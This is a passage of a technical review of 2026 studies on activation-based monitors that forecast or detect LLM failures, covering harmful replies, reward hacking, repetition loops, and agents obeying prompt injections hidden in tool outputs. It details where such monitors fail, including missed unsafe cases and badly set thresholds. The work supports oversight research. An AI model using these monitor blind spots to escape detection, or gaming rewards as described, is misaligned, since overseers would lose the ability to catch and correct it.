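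Probes trained on the state just before a reply did better, although the researchers had not trained them to look ahead. As the researchers applied them to more of the reasoning, F1 rose steadily from about 0.50 with none of it to between 0.75 and 0.80 with all of it. They estimate that a reliable prediction requires about half the reasoning.

Only the scores at zero sentences use no reasoning, and they are weak. If 27 percent of replies were safe, as in the main StrongReject test, a monitor that always predicted "safe" would have an F1 of 0.43. Chan and colleagues also don't say which token the probe reads at zero sentences.

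These scores do not rule out a good prompt-only monitor. StrongReject has only 313 prompts, and each one supplies a single example for a given number of sentences read and number still to come. The probes trained just before the reply had many more examples, but almost all of these came from inside the reasoning, so the probes' weights may not suit the end of the prompt.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes to detect when a model chose a hinted option only because of the hint. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as "An expert indicates the answer is A." A probe on the last layer, applied just before the first reasoning token, did about as well as GPT-5-nano did when given the full reasoning. Probes at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano.

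The first of those results is a prompt-only forecast, but the gap between the two probes doesn't measure what the reasoning adds, because their tasks differ. The probe used before the reasoning has to separate switched answers from all others, including those where the model resisted the hint. The one used afterwards considers only cases where the model chose the hinted option. The researchers also excluded cases whose reasoning mentioned the hint, which an operator could not do before the reasoning exists.

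Reading further into the reasoning does not always help. When Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to recover which option the hint had named, accuracy was high at the start of the reasoning, near chance in the middle and higher again near the end.

### Answers that a probe can read before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) predict the final answer from the prompt alone. They give five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about Iwo Jima that mentions an iPhone contains an anachronism. Each prompt ends with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe reads the activation at that final colon. The probe's direction is the difference between the average activations before "yes" answers and before "no" answers. The order of the options varies at random, so the probe can't just predict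 a letter.

| Task | AUROC across the five models | Change in accuracy when the model reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | −10 to +12 points |
| Acceptable social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | −1 to +3 points |
| Plausible sentences about sports | 0.81–0.96 | +7 to +11 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0 to +24 points |

The researchers used the test questions to choose the best layer, which probably inflates the scores slightly, and they report no text baseline. But the probe evidently does more than recognise the correct answer. With reasoning, Qwen2.5 1.5B answered only 67 percent of the anachronism questions correctly. If its errors were spread evenly over both answers, a perfect detector of anachronisms would predict the model's answers with an AUROC of about 0.67, whereas the probe reached 0.988.

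Cox and colleagues attribute the lower scores on logic to models working out the answer as they reason. This explains the difference between tasks better than the difference between models. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on logic and had the highest AUROC there, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest. The smaller model may have been guessing, and a prompt-only monitor cannot predict random guesses.

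A forecast from the prompt can be accurate under normal conditions and still fail if something unexpected enters the reasoning. Cox and colleagues took 50 correct answers for each pair of model and task and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the model changed at most 20 percent of its answers. But Gemma 2 9B changed 52 percent of its answers about sports, a task on which the probe had an AUROC of 0.956. When the researchers instead inserted reasoning that implied the wrong answer, every model changed more than half its answers about anachronisms, the task where the probe was nearly perfect.

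These five models had no special training for long reasoning. On GPT-OSS-20B, which did, the AUROC was much lower on every task except anachronisms.

### What steering adds

A probe can predict an answer from a feature that has no influence on it. To test for influence, Cox and colleagues steered the models by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations during generation. They pushed towards "no" on questions the model had correctly answered "yes", and vice versa. In the abstract of an earlier version, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, they report that steering flipped over 50 percent of answers, but in the later abstract they give no figure and write only that it "often" flipped them.

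A model that steering had reduced to guessing between two options would also flip about half its answers, so the comparison with random directions of the same length is more informative than the flip rate. Those random directions flipped at most about half the answers, and the probe's direction always flipped more. This is good evidence that the probe's direction affects the answer, at least in these five models. In GPT-OSS-20B, steering had almost no effect, even on anachronisms.

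Some steered replies contained invented facts that supported the new answer, such as the claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others contained correct facts followed by the opposite conclusion. The researchers had a language model classify 200 flipped replies twice. In the first round, it classified 108 of them as containing both a false statement and a conclusion that did not follow. Many of the flips may therefore come from damaged reasoning.

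The experiment leaves open whether the model had decided on its answer before reasoning. The researchers steered every generated token, including the final answer, so they may have pushed the model directly towards the word "yes" or "no". They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer phrase. The steering also began after the prompt, so it never changed the activation that the probe reads. Changing only that activation and then letting the model generate normally would test more directly for an early decision. An operator who only wants an alarm doesn't need to settle this, because a reliable correlation is enough.

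### Twenty-two rollouts about a car wash

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, looked for an early commitment without training a probe. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The car has to be there, so the right answer is to drive, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 rollouts. Jo then used an activation oracle to interpret the model's activations in 22 of the rollouts. Just before the model committed to an answer, the oracle predicted "walk" in 15 of the 22. On unrelated prompts, 4 of the oracle's 23 clear answers were "walk".

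The oracle's output would not work as a forecast. It predicted "walk" in 10 of the 16 rollouts that ended in "walk", but also in 5 of the 6 that ended in "drive". In addition, most of the positions it read were inside generated text. At the start of the assistant's turn, it predicted "walk" in 6 of the 16 walking rollouts, and the change between that point and just before the commitment was not statistically significant.

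Jo calls the evidence preliminary because it comes from one model, one question, one layer and a non-random sample. The oracle was also very sensitive to wording. Even with access to the answer tokens, it identified "walk" in only 2 of 16 cases when asked what the model would answer, but in 11 of 16 when asked to choose between walking and driving.

### Whether the reward-hacking signal comes before the hack

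Reward hacking means exploiting a scoring rule without doing the task properly, for example by filling an essay with keywords that the grader counts. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on examples of this behaviour. They also fine-tuned control versions on ordinary instructions, and mixed versions on data in which 5 to 90 percent of the examples were hacks.

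The monitor uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a long list of features, most of them zero for any one token. A linear classifier turns the features at each token into a probability of hacking. The monitor then averages these probabilities over the last four layers and over the whole reasoning text, or over the whole answer if there is no reasoning. It raises an alarm if the average is at least 0.5.

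On direct answers, the monitor's F1 against GPT-4o's judgements was between 0.76 and 0.96 for the models trained partly or entirely on hacks. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what share of the answers were hacks. If 82 percent were, a monitor that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.90.

Wilhelm and colleagues say that the signal often appears early, but the timing depends on the model. In Llama, the scores were high at the start of the reasoning and then fell. In Qwen, they rose towards the end. In Falcon, they rose late in the versions trained on 5 or 10 percent hacks and were more even in the others.

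"Early" here means early in the text. The researchers did not mark where a hack begins, so nobody can tell whether the score rises before then. They also trained the classifier to distinguish the fully hack-trained model from the control, so every token from the hack-trained model counted as a positive example, even in honest passages. A high score at the first reasoning token may show only that fine-tuning changed the model's activations in general.

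The alarm also comes later than the first high score, because the monitor raises it only after averaging over the whole text. If the model reasons before answering, the alarm can still come before the final answer, but otherwise the answer is already complete.

### AERIC and the stored prompt summary

The monitor in *AERIC* (2026) does use the onset in training. Its main training data mark where harmful text begins, and part of the monitor learns to give high scores when that point is at most 16 tokens away. AERIC reads the activation h at each answer token and also keeps p, a summary of the prompt's activations computed before the answer starts. It combines three linear scores:

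score = f(h) − α · c(h) + β · r(h − p)

The first score, f, rises as harm approaches. The second, c, rises for safe or supportive text and so lowers the total. The third, r, is meant to measure unsafe drift relative to the prompt. The weights α and β are fixed after training. AERIC then keeps a running average, 0.3 times the new score plus 0.7 times the previous average, and raises an alarm when the average reaches a threshold.

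The researchers tested AERIC on DiaSafety, whose chat replies can be harmful only in context, and on Harmful Advice. The table shows AUROCs with activations from Qwen3-8B.

| Scores included | DiaSafety | Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
| f | 0.684 | 0.687 |
| f and c | 0.699 | 0.843 |
| f, c and r | 0.714 | 0.858 |

The full monitor beat Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate safety classifier that reads text as it appears and scored 0.683 and 0.822. But these are not early-warning results, because they use the running average at the end of a completed response. Each new token multiplies the weight of the earlier average by 0.7, so after ten tokens that average keeps only about 3 percent of its weight, and the last ten tokens account for about 97 percent of the final score.

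Adding r, the only part that uses the prompt summary, raised AUROC by 0.015 on both benchmarks. This gain can't all be attributed to the prompt, because r is linear and therefore equals w·h − w·p plus a constant. Here w·h is another score computed from the answer, and w·p only shifts every score in a response by the same amount.

Training does not teach r how to use the prompt either. It compares an unsafe and a safe response to the same prompt, so the summary cancels out:

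r(h_unsafe − p) − r(h_safe − p) = w·(h_unsafe − h_safe)

The ablation in *AERIC* does not include a test with r(h) in place of r(h − p), which would show what the stored summary contributes.

A separate test measured how early AERIC raised an alarm on 904 harmful requests from two collections. The researchers instructed the models not to refuse, and set the threshold so that at most 10 percent of safe responses in the calibration data raised an alarm. Depending on the model and collection, AERIC flagged 47 to 74 percent of requests within 64 answer tokens. Stopping at the alarm would have withheld 24 to 42 answer tokens on average. In a timing test, AERIC slowed generation by 2.3 percent, compared with 79 percent for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

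Between 74 and 93 percent of the alarms AERIC raised within 64 tokens came within the first eight. An answer rarely contains much harmful detail by then, so AERIC may be reacting mainly to the request, which the activations already reflected at the end of the prompt. The two collections contain no harmless requests, so they can't show how often AERIC would stop a good answer to a sensitive question. Running a prompt-only probe on the same requests, along with harmless ones on similar topics, would show whether waiting for those eight tokens improves the alarm.

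## Detecting a repetition loop and warning of one

The tests of AERIC counted tokens from the start of the answer, so they do not show whether its alarms came before the harm. De Negri and colleagues instead count from the token where the failure begins. They study repetition loops, in which a model repeats a phrase or pattern without making progress until it reaches its token limit.

### How a response gets stuck

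*FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) treats entering a loop and staying in it as separate risks. The risk of staying depends on the probability, at each token, that the repetition continues. If that probability is 0.9999, a loop has a 74 percent chance of lasting another 3,000 tokens, compared with 5 percent if it is 0.999.

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) explains why loops tend to last. The model attends mostly to the first few tokens and the most recent ones, so once the recent text is repetitive, the model assigns a higher probability to repeating it again. The activations also change sharply, and in two reasoning models a linear classifier separated loops from normal text with an AUROC of at least 0.998. A loop is therefore easy to recognise once it has started, but a warning has to rely on what comes before it.

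### Where the loop begins

De Negri and colleagues sampled responses from Apertus 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. They counted every response that ended before the limit as healthy. They used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge whether each of the others had fallen into a loop and to quote the words where the repeating pattern first occurs. The onset of the loop is the first token of that quotation. If a response ends by repeating "Let me check again", the onset is the first "Let", before anything has repeated.

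Some repetition is legitimate. A model that tests N = 41, then N = 42, may use the same sentence each time while checking a new number. The judge's instructions suggest imagining the response with every occurrence but the first deleted. If that would remove information needed for the task, the repetition is probably useful. Most of the 17 loop verdicts that human reviewers overturned were for this kind of repetition.

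The reviewers also checked the onsets and kept the judge's position for 74 percent of the loops on Apertus, 92 percent on Llama and 87 percent on Mistral. On Apertus, the judge had placed 10 of 139 onsets between 380 and 1,250 tokens too late. An error like that makes an alarm raised after the loop has started look like a warning. Only one person read each response, so how often two reviewers would agree is unknown.

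### Scoring alarms against the onset

De Negri and colleagues call their evaluation protocol PREWARN. It works for any failure with a marked onset and has three steps:

1. Set the threshold on validation data. For loops, the main results allow at most 5 percent of healthy responses to raise an alarm. For harmful content, where a miss may cost more than a false alarm, an operator could limit the share of missed failures instead.
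2. Run the monitor on the test responses without changing the threshold. It flags every token whose score reaches the threshold, and the first flagged token is the first alarm.
3. Compare the flagged tokens with the onset.

To classify a finished response, the monitor uses the highest score of any token, and AUROC measures how well those scores rank looping responses above healthy ones. For detection, the main measure is the share of looping responses that raise an alarm at any point. Early warning has three measures:

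- The early-warning rate is the share of first alarms that come before the onset, among looping responses that raise an alarm.
- The lead is the median distance from the onset to the first alarm in those responses. De Negri and colleagues give early alarms a negative number.
- Warning coverage is the share of tokens the monitor flags in the 256 positions just before the onset, over all looping responses.

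Suppose a response of 4,096 tokens starts to loop at token 1,000, so the warning window covers tokens 744 to 999. Three hypothetical monitors each give their highest score, 0.99, to token 3,000.

| Monitor | Flagged tokens | First alarm relative to onset | Share of warning window flagged | Share of loop flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 870–899, 950–983 and 1,050–4,096 | −130 | 64/256 = 0.25 | 0.98 |
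| B | 1,100–4,096 | +100 | 0 | 0.97 |
| C | 12 and 1,100–4,096 | −988 | 0 | 0.97 |

The response has the same highest score under all three monitors, so it contributes equally to their AUROCs. Monitor A gives a usable warning, but monitor B does not. Monitor C's flag at token 12 counts as a very early warning, but it may be an accident.

De Negri and colleagues therefore compare each monitor with random alarms, where each token has the same small probability of being flagged, set to use up the false-alarm budget. On Apertus, 25 percent of the random first alarms came before the onset.

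Random alarms also had an AUROC of 0.89 on Apertus, because looping responses are longer. If every token gets a random score, the highest score across two responses is equally likely to fall on any of their tokens. A looping response of 4,096 tokens therefore outranks a healthy one of 500 tokens with probability 4,096/4,596, or 0.89.

### Nearly equal AUROCs, very different warnings

The probes read the activation at each generated token and train on a target that turns positive 256 tokens before the onset. A frozen probe uses the model's activations as they are. An adapted probe also trains small additions to the weights of the layers below it, so it needs a second pass through those layers. The token-limit rule does no training and flags only the last token of a response that reaches 4,096 tokens. These are the results at the 5 percent budget, with both probes reading the same layer:

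| Model | Monitor | AUROC | Early-warning rate | Median first alarm | Warning coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Random alarms | 0.890 | 25% | – | about 0 |
| Apertus | Token-limit rule | 0.9990 | 0% | 3,276 tokens late | 0 |
| Apertus | Frozen probe | 0.9994 | 66% | 172 early | 0.19 |
| Apertus | Adapted probe | 0.9991 | 70% | 214 early | 0.52 |
| Llama | Random alarms | 0.881 | 34% | – | about 0 |
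| Llama | Token-limit rule | 0.9988 | 0% | 2,958 late | 0 |
| Llama | Frozen probe | 0.9986 | 59% | 137 early | 0.09 |
| Llama | Adapted probe | 0.9980 | 66% | 236 early | 0.49 |
| Mistral | Random alarms | 0.903 | 17% | – | about 0 |
| Mistral | Token-limit rule | 0.9995 | 0% | 3,688 late | 0 |
| Mistral | Frozen probe | 0.992 | 26% | 108 late | 0.03 |
| Mistral | Adapted probe | 0.994 | 31% | 76 late | 0.15 |

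The token-limit rule can never warn of a loop, because it fires when there is nothing left to generate. Yet on Apertus its AUROC is only 0.0004 below that of a probe that warns before most loops, and on Mistral it is the highest in the table.

Mistral's frozen probe detects 99 percent of loops, but usually after they start. It flags the tokens just before the onset no more often than earlier ones. On Apertus and Llama, the frozen probe flags tokens in the warning window about three times as often as tokens before it, which suggests that it picks up signs of the approaching loop.

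The random early-warning rates are a stricter standard than they look because they count only looping responses with a random alarm, which were 32 percent of all looping responses on Apertus. Over all loops, a random alarm preceded the onset in about 8 percent on Apertus, 10 percent on Llama and 6 percent on Mistral. Those figures are closer to what a pure detector would achieve if it caught every loop after the onset and raised only accidental alarms before it. The Mistral probe's 26 percent is well above chance by that standard, though the probe still gives no early warning in about three of every four loops.

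The same correction applies to the six untrained baselines. De Negri and colleagues found that none of them warned much more often than random alarms. One baseline measures how many recent word sequences repeat earlier ones. Its early-warning rate was 30 percent on Apertus and 36 percent on Llama, which is close to the rates for random alarms but several times what a pure detector would reach by chance.

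Even on Apertus, most alarms would be false. The test set has 116 loops and about 3,530 healthy responses. The frozen probe flags nearly all the loops and 5.6 percent of the healthy responses, or about 198. Roughly 37 percent of the flagged responses therefore contain a loop, and about 24 percent of the flagged responses contain a loop that comes after the alarm.

Whether a late alarm is still useful depends on the failure. A typical loop on Mistral runs for about 3,700 tokens, so stopping it 108 tokens after it starts would still avoid most of the wasted computation. If the failure were a leaked password, an alarm 108 tokens late would be useless.

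### Choosing a probe by its AUROC

De Negri and colleagues compared 27 ways of training a probe on Apertus. The AUROCs ranged only from 0.9975 to 0.9998, while warning coverage ranged from 0.04 to 0.58.

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so it is 1 for identical rankings and 0 when half the pairs are in each order. The validation and test rankings of the probes by AUROC had a τ of 0.79, so the small differences between probes were fairly stable. But the validation ranking by AUROC had a τ of only 0.33 with the test ranking by warning coverage, which means that about a third of the pairs were in the wrong order. The validation ranking by warning coverage had a τ of 0.94 with that same test ranking.

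At layer 15, the probe with the best validation AUROC covered less than a third as much of the warning window as the adapted probe. Most of that loss comes from not choosing the adapted probe. Among frozen probes alone, choosing by AUROC reduced coverage by a factor of only 1.2.

Two sets of scores can have the same response-level AUROC but trigger first alarms at very different times. De Negri and colleagues showed this with an artificial test on one frozen probe's scores. In one version, they shuffled the scores within each response, which kept the highest score but spread high scores over the whole text. In the other, they kept only the highest score and set the rest to the minimum. Both versions had the original AUROC of 0.9998. At a 1 percent false-alarm budget, 96 percent of first alarms came before the onset in the shuffled version, compared with 1 percent in the other. Shuffling needs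 the finished response, so nobody could use it as a monitor.

### Unfamiliar prompts and stricter thresholds

De Negri and colleagues kept two sources for testing, which contain programming competition problems and medical questions. The frozen probes gave fewer early warnings on these prompts, although their AUROCs rose to 0.9989 on Mistral and to nearly 1 on the other two models. For Llama, the early-warning rate fell from 59 to 20 percent, and the median first alarm came 83 tokens after the onset.

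De Negri and colleagues report this as a failure to transfer, but the false-alarm rates suggest that the threshold is part of the cause. Each cell below gives the frozen probe's early-warning rate, then its false-alarm rate on the test responses.

| Model | Familiar sources, 5% budget | Familiar sources, 1% budget | Unfamiliar sources, 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 66%, 5.6% | 43%, 1.4% | 46%, 0.3% |
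| Llama | 59%, 5.4% | 18%, 1.2% | 20%, 0.3% |
| Mistral | 26%, 5.2% | 8%, 1.5% | 12%, 0.3% |

Healthy responses to the unfamiliar prompts got lower scores, so a threshold meant to allow 5 percent false alarms allowed only 0.3 percent. The probes then gave warnings about as often as they had on familiar prompts under the 1 percent false-alarm budget. Setting a new threshold, which would require only healthy responses from the new sources, might restore some of the warnings. The Apertus figure is especially uncertain because it comes from 24 loops.

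The average over both sources can also hide large differences. One adapted probe on Llama, which read layer 6, warned before 53 percent of loops overall, but the rate was 95 percent for programming problems and 2 percent for medical questions. An operator who checked only the combined rate would not expect the medical alarms to be almost always late.

### Length and the choice of onset

On Apertus and Llama, loops typically begin after a healthy response would have ended. A probe could therefore warn of many loops just by tracking how long the response has run. De Negri and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that all their probes flagged healthy responses more often as the responses got longer.

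The token-limit rule doesn't test this possibility because it raises an alarm only at the last token. A better length baseline would raise an alarm as soon as a response grew longer than 95 percent of healthy validation responses. It would meet the same 5 percent limit on false alarms and warn of every loop that started after that point. De Negri and colleagues did not include such a rule, so it is unclear how much of the probes' early warning depends on more than length.

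The lead times also depend on where a study marks the onset. Suppose a loop repeats every 200 tokens and the alarm comes 108 tokens after the start of the first cycle, as it might on Mistral. De Negri and colleagues mark the onset at the start of the first cycle, so they would count the alarm as late. If they marked it where the text starts to repeat, the same alarm would come 92 tokens early. Lead times from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies mark the onset the same way.

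Duan and colleagues use the later convention for their own warning system. They score each sentence i of a model's reasoning with a linear classifier, giving x_i, and keep a running total:

S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + x_i − r)

Here r is the average score in responses that do not loop. The total grows when several sentences score above that average. The system raises an alarm if the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row. Across eight reasoning models, the system warned before the repetition in 64 to 76 percent of looping responses, on average more than 1,300 tokens ahead. It also flagged 24 to 34 percent of responses that did not loop.

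Duan and colleagues call these false-alarm rates low, but their test sets contain about as many looping responses as normal ones. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the system warned of 74 percent of loops and flagged 24 percent of normal responses. On SuperGPQA, a collection of graduate-level questions, 6 percent of this model's responses contained a loop of the kind the system targets. If the same rates held there, 1,000 responses would produce about 44 early warnings and 226 false alarms.

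### Warnings from the first few hundred tokens

A prediction made early in a response would have less repeated text to rely on. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) tried to predict whether the same DeepSeek model would finish reasoning on each of 200 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. In their first run, it was still reasoning at the 10,000-token limit on 87 of them. They then repeated the run and trained probes on activations at nine points between the 50th and 300th generated tokens, with AUROCs from 0.56 to 0.62.

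Even these weak scores may overstate what the probes can do. Oladri and colleagues replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus that value, so a useless probe would average above 0.5. If they did this separately for each of their five test groups of 40 problems, it would average about 0.58.

A simpler forecast, based only on a problem's position in its contest, would do better. Each AIME contest has 15 problems, and the later ones are usually harder. Of the 87 problems the model did not finish in the first run, 41 were among the last five in their contest, compared with 18 of the 113 it finished. Predicting that the model will fail to finish the last five problems in each contest and will finish the rest gives an AUROC of 0.66. A probe that reads generated text should have to beat a forecast based on the question's difficulty before anyone credits it with detecting something during the reasoning.

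Other failures are also harder to forecast than to detect. Raghav's probe flags the agent call that leaks a secret, but is much worse at predicting a leak one call ahead.

### Could the prompt reveal a coming loop?

None of these results comes from a prompt-only monitor. Oladri and colleagues deliberately excluded activations from the prefill. De Negri and colleagues report no score for the last prompt token or for the first generated token alone, and their closest evidence pools all positions more than 1,024 tokens before the onset. On Apertus, the adapted probes flagged these positions more often than they flagged healthy responses at any of the first 2,048 positions. De Negri and colleagues suggest that the probes predict long in advance that a response will degenerate.

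That judgement could come from the prompt or from the generated text. Only loops that start after token 1,024 have positions that far before the onset, and by then a response may already be wandering or partly repetitive.

The ten responses to each prompt could give a first estimate of how well a prompt-only monitor could do. The main Apertus test set has 365 prompts and 116 loops. If about a dozen prompts led to a loop every time and the rest never did, a perfect prompt-only monitor could warn of every loop without a false alarm. If instead 116 prompts each had a loop rate of 0.1 and the others a rate of 0, the best possible AUROC would still be 0.85, but the risky prompts would also produce 1,044 responses without loops. A monitor allowed false alarms on 5 percent of all loop-free responses could then flag only about 17 percent of the responses to the risky prompts, and would catch about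 20 of the 116 loops. Counting the loops per prompt would show which case is closer.

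## Alarms for agents under a limit on false alarms

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) points out that false alarms accumulate over an agent's task and that someone has to investigate each one before dismissing it. Gao asks what evidence researchers need before a probe's score can justify an alarm, and finds that none of four tests provides enough.

### What a claim about an alarm has to fix

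Gao lists eight things that researchers must keep fixed, because changing any of them changes what the result means. The table lists them for Gao's main test, which uses AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material the agent will read, in this case the output of a tool.

| What to fix | Meaning | In the AgentDojo test |
|---|---|---|
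| Target | the property or behaviour to predict | the agent carries out the hidden instruction |
| Observability | the information open to a monitor without activations | everything visible up to and including the tool's output |
| Identity | what training and test data must not share | the user's task |
| Timing | when the monitor reads | the first model call after the tool's output |
| Unit | what a false alarm is counted against | one attack case, which the agent attempts ten times |
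| Comparator | the baseline | word features, tool details and forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model |
| Calibration | the separate cases and the rule that set the threshold | the highest safe-attempt score in each of 100 other cases |
| Cost | computation, review time and blocked work | mostly unmeasured |

The evidence can then support one of three increasingly demanding claims:

1. The signal is readable. A probe fixed before the test ranks new cases well.
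2. The signal adds to what observers already have. Activations improve on a strong baseline that uses the same information at the same moment, by more than chance would explain. The gain is relative to that baseline, since activations contain no information that the full prompt lacks.
3. The alarm works at its budget. A threshold fixed on separate cases keeps false alarms within the limit and catches a share of failures chosen in advance, in a test with enough failures to measure that share.

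Even if the third claim were true, it would not follow that stopping the agent helps. Gao cites a critic that had an AUROC of 0.94, but whose interventions could make agents less successful.

### From one call to a whole task

At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent per call, the chance of at least one alarm in a harmless task of ten independent calls is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. With twenty calls, it is 64 percent.

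The alarm rate per call is not enough to determine the rate per task, because real alarms are rarely independent. If each task has ten calls and 5 percent of calls set off an alarm, 5 percent of tasks would be affected if the alarms in a task always occurred together, and 50 percent if no task ever had more than one. For Raghav's typical leak-free episode of 23 calls, independence would predict a 69 percent chance of an alarm, fairly close to the observed 59 percent.

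If false alarms are independent across calls, an operator who wants them in at most 5 percent of ten-call tasks needs a rate of about 0.5 percent per call. Gao avoids assuming independence by taking the highest score from each harmless unit and setting the threshold on those maxima.

### Why a 5 percent limit needs 59 harmless cases

The strictest threshold that calibration data can support is the highest score among the harmless cases. It breaks the 5 percent limit if more than 5 percent of future harmless cases would score above it. For that to happen, every calibration case must have come from the lower-scoring 95 percent. With m independent cases, the probability of this is 0.95ᵐ, or

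- 5.1 percent for 58 cases
- 4.8 percent for 59 cases

Certifying a 5 percent limit on false alarms with 95 percent confidence takes at least 59 harmless cases, and a 10 percent limit takes at least 29. Ten attempts at the same task don't count as ten cases, because they are not independent.

With more calibration cases, the threshold can be lower, though not as low as a plain 5 percent rule would set it. One of Gao's tests has 372 harmless calibration cases. The plain rule would let 18 of them exceed the threshold, while Gao's rule allows 11, or 3 percent. The stricter limit allows for chance variation in the calibration sample, but it misses some undesired behaviour that the plain rule would detect.

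The certificate gives no information about how many failures the alarm will catch. It also relies on future harmless cases coming from the same population as the calibration cases.

### Four tests at two budgets

Gao applies this procedure to four benchmarks. The table gives results for the monitors that use activations alone, with the false-alarm rate on the test data in brackets.

| Benchmark and target | When the monitor reads | AUROC | Detected, 5% budget | Detected, 10% budget |
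|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure: the input describes a high-stakes situation | input only, with no behaviour to predict | 0.945 | 50% (1.0%) | 65% (2.0%) |
| LASR: the model will refuse | before the response | 0.934 | 72% (1.8%) | 78% (8.7%) |
| AgentDojo: the agent will carry out a hidden instruction | after a tool result, before the next action | 0.803 | 5% (0%) | 53% (18.7%) |
| ST-WebAgentBench: the agent will fail its task in a web application | before each browser action | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

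The first two benchmarks support the second claim. For the high-stakes inputs, adding activations to word features raised detection from 38 to 64 percent at the 5 percent false-alarm budget. At the 10 percent budget the gain was 8 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. For refusals, the combined monitor's detection rate was 11 points above the baseline at the 5 percent budget and 4 points above it at the 10 percent budget. The refusal result is stronger evidence because its baseline includes forecasts from a language model, while the high-stakes baseline uses only word features.

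Neither benchmark supports the third claim. Detection stayed below Gao's 80 percent target. Gao had also seen earlier results on both benchmarks and had not set a minimum number of positive test cases. Gao acknowledges that the target is a project rule, and an operator might be satisfied with an alarm that predicts 72 percent of refusals and flags fewer than 2 percent of other requests.

Adding activations did not reliably improve on the baseline on the two agent benchmarks, so these benchmarks support only the first claim. ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 harmless calibration cases, too few to certify even a 10 percent limit on false alarms. In that case, Gao's procedure sets no threshold, so the monitor raises no alarms. Reporting this as a false-alarm rate of zero would be misleading, because a monitor that is switched off has the same rate.

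### None of 38 unsafe cases detected

The agent in the AgentDojo test is Qwen2.5-7B. Gao's main monitor reads the last token of the request that follows the tool's output. A secondary monitor, which averages the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 when Gao compared individual attempts. But of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, it detected none at the 5 percent threshold and 4 at the 10 percent threshold.

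These numbers are compatible because AUROC covers the whole ranking, while detection under a strict limit on false alarms depends on the highest-scoring harmless cases. Suppose 8 percent of safe attempts score above every unsafe one, and the other 92 percent score below all of them. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that flags only 5 percent of safe attempts catches no unsafe ones. Taking the maximum score over several attempts makes detection harder, because one unusually high score is enough to make a harmless case look suspicious.

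The secondary monitor also raised no false alarms at either threshold on 75 cases with a safe attempt. A lower threshold might therefore have caught some attacks without exceeding the limit on false alarms. The monitor may have failed partly because the thresholds were too high for the test cases, and not only because it ranked the cases poorly.

Gao warns that the test had too few positives, with 38 cases of an unsafe attempt instead of the 40 required by the plan fixed in advance. This shortfall alone is unlikely to explain the result. If the monitor's true detection rate were 10 percent, it would miss all 38 cases in only about 2 percent of such tests. The narrow scope is a bigger limitation, because the test covers one agent, one type of attack and four groups of tasks. At the 5 percent budget, every detection by the main monitor and the text baseline came from tasks in the messaging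 app Slack.

The main monitor, by contrast, exceeded the 10 percent budget. It flagged 14 of the 75 cases with a safe attempt, or 18.7 percent. If the calibration and test cases came from the same population, a rate this high would occur less than 0.2 percent of the time. The two sets contained different user tasks, and that was apparently enough to invalidate the certificate.

Using ten attempts per case suits a system that may retry a task, and Gao doesn't present it as an estimate for an agent that runs once. When Gao later recalculated the results with one attempt per case, the text baseline caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5 percent budget, compared with 2 of 38 with ten attempts. These samples are tiny, but they show that the number of attempts per case can change the result even when the monitor stays the same.

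Training a probe for AUROC can also lower its detection rate under a limit on false alarms. In an exploratory experiment on refusals, Gao trained a probe to rank well only where the false-alarm rate is below 10 percent. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10 percent limit rose from 78 to 81 percent, with fewer false alarms. The same approach failed at the 5 percent limit, where detection fell from 72 to 57 percent.

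### Alarms counted over a whole run

A monitor that reads an agent's recorded actions can do better under a fixed limit on false alarms, though it has more to read. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network on the text of each action and its result, and updates its estimate of the risk of failure after every step. It sets the threshold so that about 10 percent of successful runs should raise an alarm. On four agent benchmarks, the monitor flagged between 56 and 93 percent of failed runs on average. The calibration limits the false-alarm rate only on average over possible calibration samples, which is a weaker guarantee than Gao's.

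Two simpler monitors flagged 81 to 100 percent of failed runs on three of the benchmarks, but their alarms typically came just before the run ended. Huang and colleagues measure warning time back from the end of the run, while De Negri and colleagues measure it from the onset of the failure. An alarm could therefore come well before the end of a run but after the mistake that made it fail.

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) applies the alarm threshold to single steps of OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In 100 simulated episodes, the model completed 57 tasks with normal images and 17 when a black rectangle covered part of the view. A linear probe read the activation at the last action token of each step, so it is an answer-side monitor. Within the failed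 episodes, the probe ranked steps shortly before the failure above earlier steps with an AUROC of 0.972.

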